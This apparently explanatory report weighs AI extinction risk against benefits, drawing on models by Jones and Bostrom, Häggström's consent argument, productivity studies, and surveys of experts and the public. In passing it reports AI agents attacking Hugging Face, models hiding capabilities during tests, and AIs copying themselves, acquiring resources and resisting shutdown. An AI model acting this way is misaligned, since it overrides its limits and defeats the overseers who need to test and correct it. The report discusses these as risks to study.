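Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the extinction risk someone would accept from AI. Jones considers a lower discount rate, which makes future years count for more, in the case where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster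 forever. Jones therefore adds a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. In that example, someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%.

### The argument that delay costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the medical case for speed in more detail. It surprised many readers because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a view he hasn't withdrawn. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age that kill most of them.

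He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

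Society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose safety work reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate r. A year's wait lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die during that year who might have lived for centuries. Solving Bostrom's equations for the best moment gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. Bostrom uses 2.5% for m₀ (one death per 40 years of life) and 0.07% for m₁. The table applies the rule to an AI that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

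| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does because the work is soon finished.

The rule's result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which means about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year. This is less than a third of the 2.5% he assumes, since most people alive are far from old. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, using 0.8% instead lowers the risk at which launching is justified from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so 6% is too strict for a long delay. But for the next few years, assuming a constant 2.5% makes the number of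 deaths during a delay look about three times as high as it would be.

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his models, the best policy is therefore often to move quickly until that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Neither label describes this combination. "Accelerationist" would fit his view of the years before the system exists, but not what he wants done with it afterwards.

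The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income using a model with different assumptions. In both models, the people who are worst off have the strongest personal reasons for speed.

Bostrom doesn't think his calculations settle policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, governments might exempt military projects, or computing power might build up during the pause and make progress more explosive when it ends. Such models can also contain errors. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. An error in the code for this extension hid cases in which a pause was the best choice, according to a correction issued in August 2025.

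### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. In a preface to the online version, he explains that he had also planned an analysis from an impersonal perspective, which would include everyone who might ever live, but left it for later work that "might never get done".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this restriction. He credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, and notes that Bostrom's earlier work put future generations at the centre. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, a figure he considered conservative. If a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be 8,000. Including those future people raises it to ten billion. Even a delay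 of many decades would be a small loss by comparison if it lowered the risk, and Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work reached this conclusion.

Häggström doesn't base his own case on people who don't exist yet. He considers it impractical and unnecessary to bring them in, because he believes the risk to everyone now alive is already above 10%. He also worries that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of lives can make almost any action look forbidden.

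A narrower objection applies even if only living people count, because many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers people who care about others, but he reasons that an old woman's wish to protect her grandchildren roughly cancels out a young man's wish to save his parents. That covers concern for other living people but not the wish for humanity to continue. Jones acknowledges a related gap in his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks losing everyone would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept less risk than either model allows.

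Häggström's main complaint is about consent. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who at least asks his passengers, the companies have asked almost nobody. Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

Informed consent is difficult to apply to a risk that everyone shares. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, no large project would go ahead. Without that veto, some people bear a risk they rejected. Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't transfer directly and asks instead for democratic consent, with well-informed voters and election campaigns in which AI risk is a central issue. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's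 population.

A supporter of speed could answer that people who die during a pause haven't agreed to the pause either. Häggström could reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a person who cares only about the number of deaths would reject that distinction. Requiring consent also doesn't settle how fast to proceed, because a majority could vote for an early launch, and someone who insists on a vote would then have to accept it.

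A person who accepts a risk once might not accept it repeatedly. Häggström warns that if a company considers a 2% chance of extinction acceptable for one new model, it and its competitors could apply the same limit to every later model. After 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### What researchers have measured

Jones's equation needs two factual inputs, g and δ. Researchers know much more about the benefits of AI than about the chance of catastrophe. Some of the best data on the benefits comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

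*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds those changes to the product. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

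Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows as people gain experience. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so nobody can be sure how much of the gain AI caused.

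The extra code also changed how the company checked its work. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall, though this measure would miss many defects. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues suggest treating the results as an upper bound for the industry.

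A developer can submit more code without producing more software that anyone wants. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this problem in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

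| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Output after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so producing more code would do little to speed up the later stages. They also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. It's unclear from the data whether the new apps might be poor or users might need longer to find them.

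Someone arguing for speed can cite a 17-fold increase in code, while a sceptic can point out that app use hasn't grown. Both claims are true, and the two people have the same evidence, but they disagree about which number counts as a benefit. Most people care about useful software, not the amount of code, so the last row of the table and the app figures deserve the most weight.

Measuring the benefits has also become harder as more developers rely on AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, ran an experiment that required developers to do some tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. These developers may well gain the most from AI, so their absence probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. METR considers the data unreliable, but thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than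 it had before.

None of these studies measures how much AI would reduce deaths, the benefit that matters most in the models. Jones mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the evaluation of images as early signs of what AI could do for health, but the halved death rate is his assumption. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world.

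### Estimating a catastrophe without a record

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction that way. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a danger that might come from much more capable systems, so people who estimate the risk have to use other kinds of evidence.

Estimates of AI risk rely mainly on argument. Häggström's version has three premises: a machine could greatly exceed people in the abilities needed to take control of the world, developers could build one fairly soon, and its goals might conflict with human welfare unless developers ensure otherwise. The second premise draws on measured trends in AI capability, and the third draws partly on laboratory tests in which current systems behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. But a person can accept all three and still have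 no way to calculate a probability from them. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei doubts this kind of reasoning altogether because tidy stories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong.

Mathematical models don't provide the missing estimate of the risk of extinction. Jones's equation turns a hazard of 1% into a number of years, but he had to choose the 1% himself. Bostrom likewise tries starting risks from 1% to 99% without claiming to know which is right. Near misses help somewhat more. When OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to its own agents, people learned that a company's safeguards could fail, but not how often such a failure would lead to extinction.

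Companies also test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Häggström doubts that these tests can show a model is safe. Developers can try only a limited number of situations, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered a risk of this kind, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. The physicists could calculate from a theory that described nuclear reactions fairly well, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do.

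With so little to calculate from, the policy depends heavily on who has to prove what. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Someone who gives more weight to freedom or growth could instead ask critics to show that the risk is large. If neither side can prove its case, Häggström's rule blocks the release and the other rule allows it, even though both people are equally uncertain.

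### Comparing measured effects with forecasts

Researchers have observed some of AI's benefits and dangers and expect others. In public debate, however, people often compare measured benefits with forecast catastrophes, as if only the dangers were hypothetical.

| | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | more code, somewhat more released software | cures for most diseases, much longer lives, 10% growth |
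| Harms | less human review of code, biased facial recognition | extinction, lasting loss of human control |

Measured benefits are easier to argue from than extinction risk, whatever their size. They come in familiar units, and new studies add to them every few months. No study will measure how often AI causes extinction, because nobody would survive the first case to study it. A legislator can cite a figure such as 46% more pull requests without explaining the method behind it, while a colleague who fears extinction has to explain a chain of reasoning.

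The measured gains also make the forecasts seem more solid than they are. A study showing that AI speeds up programming is weak evidence that AI will cure ageing, though it may make a cure seem natural to expect. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day has the same effect. Those deaths are observed, but how many of them superintelligence would prevent, and how soon, is as much a forecast as an AI catastrophe is.

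The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* lists common objections to speculating about AI's future effects, including that it feeds hype, distracts from present harms and relies on shaky predictions. These objections apply to promised cures as much as to predicted disasters. The essay defends limited forecasting that stays close to what people can reasonably work out from present technology and institutions. A reader who accepted that limit would have to set aside much of the argument for racing ahead and much of the argument for stopping.

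Jones gives another reason to treat the two forecasts alike. AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same futures in which it transforms living standards, because both outcomes require extremely capable systems. Someone who confidently expects AI to end disease but dismisses extinction as science fiction therefore needs a separate reason to think such systems would be easy to control. Anyone who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to be dangerous should also expect less from it in medicine.

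The two forecasts differ in whether people could learn from being wrong. Cures can arrive one at a time, so a cautious society could get some of the benefit and update its expectations along the way. If the cures never came, people would be about as healthy as before. Extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake, so a society can't wait to see whether it happens before deciding how cautious to be. This is a reason for caution that measured benefits can't cancel out, although a person who expects AI to save her life soon might still decide that the risk is worth taking.

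Someone who rejects all forecasts equally has to change more than one number in the models. If γ is 2, removing the expected fall in mortality lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's second model from 29% to 4.9%. Removing the forecast of 10% growth as well lowers the acceptable risk to zero, but rejecting all forecasts also removes any reason to suppose that AI carries a risk of extinction. She would then have to judge AI policy on effects such as 30% more software releases and less human review of code, which provide very little support for either a shutdown or a race.

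## Whether AI experts fall into two camps

Jones and Bostrom calculated what a person with given values and estimates should want. Surveys show which beliefs and wishes AI experts actually combine, and so whether they form two groups that could be called "safety-focused" and "accelerationist".

Opinions can correlate without dividing people into groups. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but humans don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one, because most people are somewhere in the middle. To find two camps among AI experts, a survey would have to show both that certain opinions go together and that few experts hold intermediate or mixed views.

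### Beliefs that go together

The study that comes closest to finding two camps is a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field concluded that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, which he called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took the survey. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

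Field based nine statements on common objections to AI safety from earlier interviews with researchers. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
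| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

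The first three statements form the "tool" cluster and the next two form the "agent" cluster. (Field's abstract reports the 77% figure as 78%.) People who held the tool beliefs also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

Field's clusters are groups of statements, not groups of respondents. He calculated how closely the answers to each pair of statements correlated, kept the statements with the strongest correlations, and drew a line between any two whose correlation was at least 0.25.

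This method would probably have produced two clusters even if there were no gap between worried and unworried experts. Suppose experts differed only in how worried they were, and most were moderately worried. The more worried ones would agree more that researchers should be concerned and less that the risks are overstated. Worried statements would then correlate with one another, and so would reassuring ones. If Field had written "understated" instead of "overstated", that statement would probably have joined the other cluster. A correlation of 0.25 is also fairly weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

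Many respondents mixed the two viewpoints. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that commentators exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to work on it. Field's averages and spreads also imply that about a fifth of respondents or more gave the neutral answer on whether AIs will lack goals of their own, and the same is true of the statement about self-preservation.

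The safety researchers do differ from the other groups, especially on whether people can always turn an AI off. But each of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The academics and industry workers, who made up most of the sample, averaged near the middle of the scale on the first three statements.

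Latent profile analysis comes closer to testing for camps, because it groups people instead of statements. Bao, Calice and Brossard applied it to 2,352 AI scientists, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were "ambiguous", 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent. The method can divide a continuous range of opinion into groups, so these five may not be distinct. But the ambivalent scientists don't obviously fit into either camp of a two-camp account.

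### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard the name. Even for the alignment problem, 33% had at most heard the name.

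Respondents who knew these concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Concern about AI could also lead people to learn about safety concepts, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work. Many of the same experts didn't know much about some ordinary machine learning concepts either. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool.

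An experiment within the survey gives Field's explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read, such as a warning about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the passages caused the shift. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a thorough education in the subject would do.

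None of Field's statements is about a law. His respondents gave no policy preferences except whether they wanted AGI sooner or later, and he didn't ask which labels they used. Nobody can therefore apply the error-reduction test to his results.

### Optimists who take extinction seriously

The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, which 2,778 AI researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report of that survey, found that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level or better AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

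These answers are consistent. Someone who puts 60% on a good outcome, 30% on a neutral one and 10% on extinction would be right to call herself an optimist. The label "accelerationist" would fit her expectations, but the 10% chance of extinction might lead her to support mandatory testing.

AI Impacts followed its 2023 survey with a new edition, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the new edition, which had 1,580 respondents. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 averages for that question.

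| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which every occupation has a 50% chance of being automatable | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. If people tend to answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion could move the median that much.

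The 2024 answers don't suggest two separate groups. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Half were therefore between 1% and 25%. If researchers were split into one camp certain that AI is safe and another expecting doom, few answers would fall in that range.

An observer could still divide experts into two groups by choosing a cutoff, but the figures give no reason to treat either 10% or 25% as the natural boundary between camps. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so a cutoff there splits them almost evenly. A cutoff at 25% would put only 26% of them in the more worried group.

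One limit of these numbers is that about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its list. Another limit is that the answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. A world in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people should be close to one in which every occupation could be automated, but the typical forecasts for when each would arrive were 56 years apart.

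Who chooses to answer may matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the extinction question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 2023 average.

### What researchers worry about and what they want

O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, object to asking for probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They surveyed authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

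Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) all came up more often. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about something she considers nearly certain. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, although some answers may appear under two headings. That would be slightly more than the biggest single category, but still a small minority.

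Even specialists in AI risk disagree about what to fear most. In late 2025 researchers at MIT and elsewhere questioned 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No risk appeared on more than 27% of the experts' lists of their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the centralisation of power and then disinformation. You couldn't tell which danger one of these experts wants a law to address just from knowing that she is safety-focused.

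The London survey also asked about wishes. On balance the researchers were positive about AI: 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Yet their views on policy don't look like a package from either camp:

- Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.
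- Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source.
- A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.
- Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

Accelerationists usually defend open models, and safety advocates are more likely to want developers held responsible for harm. Each idea had the support of most researchers, so at least one in six must have supported both. Those researchers may not all have meant the same thing, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source" or ask what form responsibility should take.

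About half the researchers thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). These may be different people, enthusiasts and worriers who share a belief about AGI that other researchers don't hold. Among researchers who didn't think AGI inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did. The labels "safety" and "accelerationist" would therefore separate the worriers from the enthusiasts but wouldn't describe the researchers who doubt that AGI is inevitable.

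O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, surveyed only in English and drew more than three-quarters of their sample from universities and research organisations. People working in companies were somewhat more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, so a survey with more of them might have shown less concern about AI.

All these answers about what respondents wanted also date from 2024, before the incidents and pauses of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Different surveys reach different people, so comparing this one with those from 2024 doesn't reliably show how opinion changed. Still, it would be risky to infer from the earlier optimism that most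 AI researchers now oppose a slowdown.

### Why the most and least worried disagree

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the range of views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were "sceptics" and 11 were "concerned". Each sceptic had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Rosenberg and colleagues expected them to give probabilities above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

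Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the study can't show that experts in general form two camps. It can only help explain why those people disagreed.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

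| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The institute had selected the two groups for their disagreement, yet the final estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant were less than half a percentage point apart. The spread of estimates among the concerned participants was also larger than the gap between the two groups' medians.

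The discussions changed participants' estimates very little. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, soon after the release of GPT-4. The participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates changed so little.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap, given how likely each participant thought each answer was. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would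 be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

One reason is that the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Evidence about AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, would have done little to change either group's views.

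Beliefs about the longer term explained more. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
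- how well society would respond to the danger

Much of the gap was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population, the two groups' median probabilities were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

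These forecasts reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived. Neither starting point is specifically about AI, which may be why new facts about AI changed the forecasts so little.

Sceptics who gave low estimates of the risk weren't always relaxed about policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

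### Policies that people with opposite forecasts support

Two of the most widely read forecasts of 2025 described very different futures. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI automates AI research, which quickly leads to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. In July 2025, some of the people behind the two works spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

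That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* contributors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

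They nevertheless agree on several policies:

- Society should invest in alignment research, and also in controls that would work if alignment failed.
- Nobody should give current AIs autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine the models during and after training.
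- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to track and evaluate AI.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI, and information about capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.
- The spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

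These measures make sense under both forecasts. If AI develops slowly, audits and incident reports help people fix ordinary failures, and if it develops quickly, the same reports might give the public some warning. People who fear superintelligence don't necessarily want less AI everywhere, as the last item shows. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that present-day AI is a normal technology and object mainly to the race towards something much stronger.

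The statement is weaker evidence about accelerationists, because none of the participants represents their view. Someone like Andreessen would probably object to mandatory disclosure and audits as legal barriers, even if he shared one side's forecast. The statement also leaves out the questions that would be hardest to agree on, including preemption, restrictions on open-weight models and whether to pause development.

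The two sides still disagree about how to prepare for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can provide much of the protection if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* contributors expect those controls to fail as AIs become superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, also rejects the idea that governments should give risks lower priority because they are speculative or not immediate. Both sides would give a legislator much the same advice about audits, but they could differ sharply on how much to spend now on controlling systems that don't yet exist.

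## Whether the public falls into the same camps

Converse found that the public's political opinions were only loosely connected. If its opinions on AI are just as loosely connected, the labels "safety-focused" and "accelerationist" should fit voters even less well than they fit researchers. Most people in recent surveys favour regulating AI and put safety ahead of innovation, but whether they form a safety camp depends on what they mean by "safety" and on whether they share the camp's other opinions.

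### Choosing between invented laws

The most detailed evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

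That question can't reveal priorities, because agreeing with it doesn't require giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment. In this method, researchers describe each option as a bundle of features, vary the features at random, and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. Here the options were invented proposals for regulating AI, and each had three features:

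- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would write the rules, government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

Respondents had to choose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Because the proposals' other features varied at random, a safety proposal was no more likely than an innovation proposal to involve government control or international rules. If people picked safety proposals more often, it must have been because of the purpose itself.

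People did pick them more often, by about 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

A gap of 12 points means that respondents picked about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't show which purpose respondents preferred. When the purposes differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference but far from a unanimous one. For comparison, they chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, whatever it contained. This doesn't distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

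The average doesn't show whether there are two camps. It would be 60% if nearly everyone leaned slightly towards safety, but also if 60% of people always chose safety and 40% never did.

### Three preferences that don't form a package

The national results don't match the activists' camps. If the public were divided the same way, people who favoured innovation would probably also want firms to write the rules.

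| Country | Purpose | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | safety | firms, slightly | international |
| China | safety, weakly | government | national |
| Germany | safety | government | international |
| India | safety, weakly | no clear preference | international |
| South Africa | safety | no clear preference | international |
| United Kingdom | safety | government | international |
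| United States | safety | government | no clear preference |

How much a country's public cares about safety doesn't predict whether it wants government or technology firms to set the rules. Brazilians want safety but slightly prefer to leave the rules to technology firms, while Chinese respondents favour government control but care less about safety than most.

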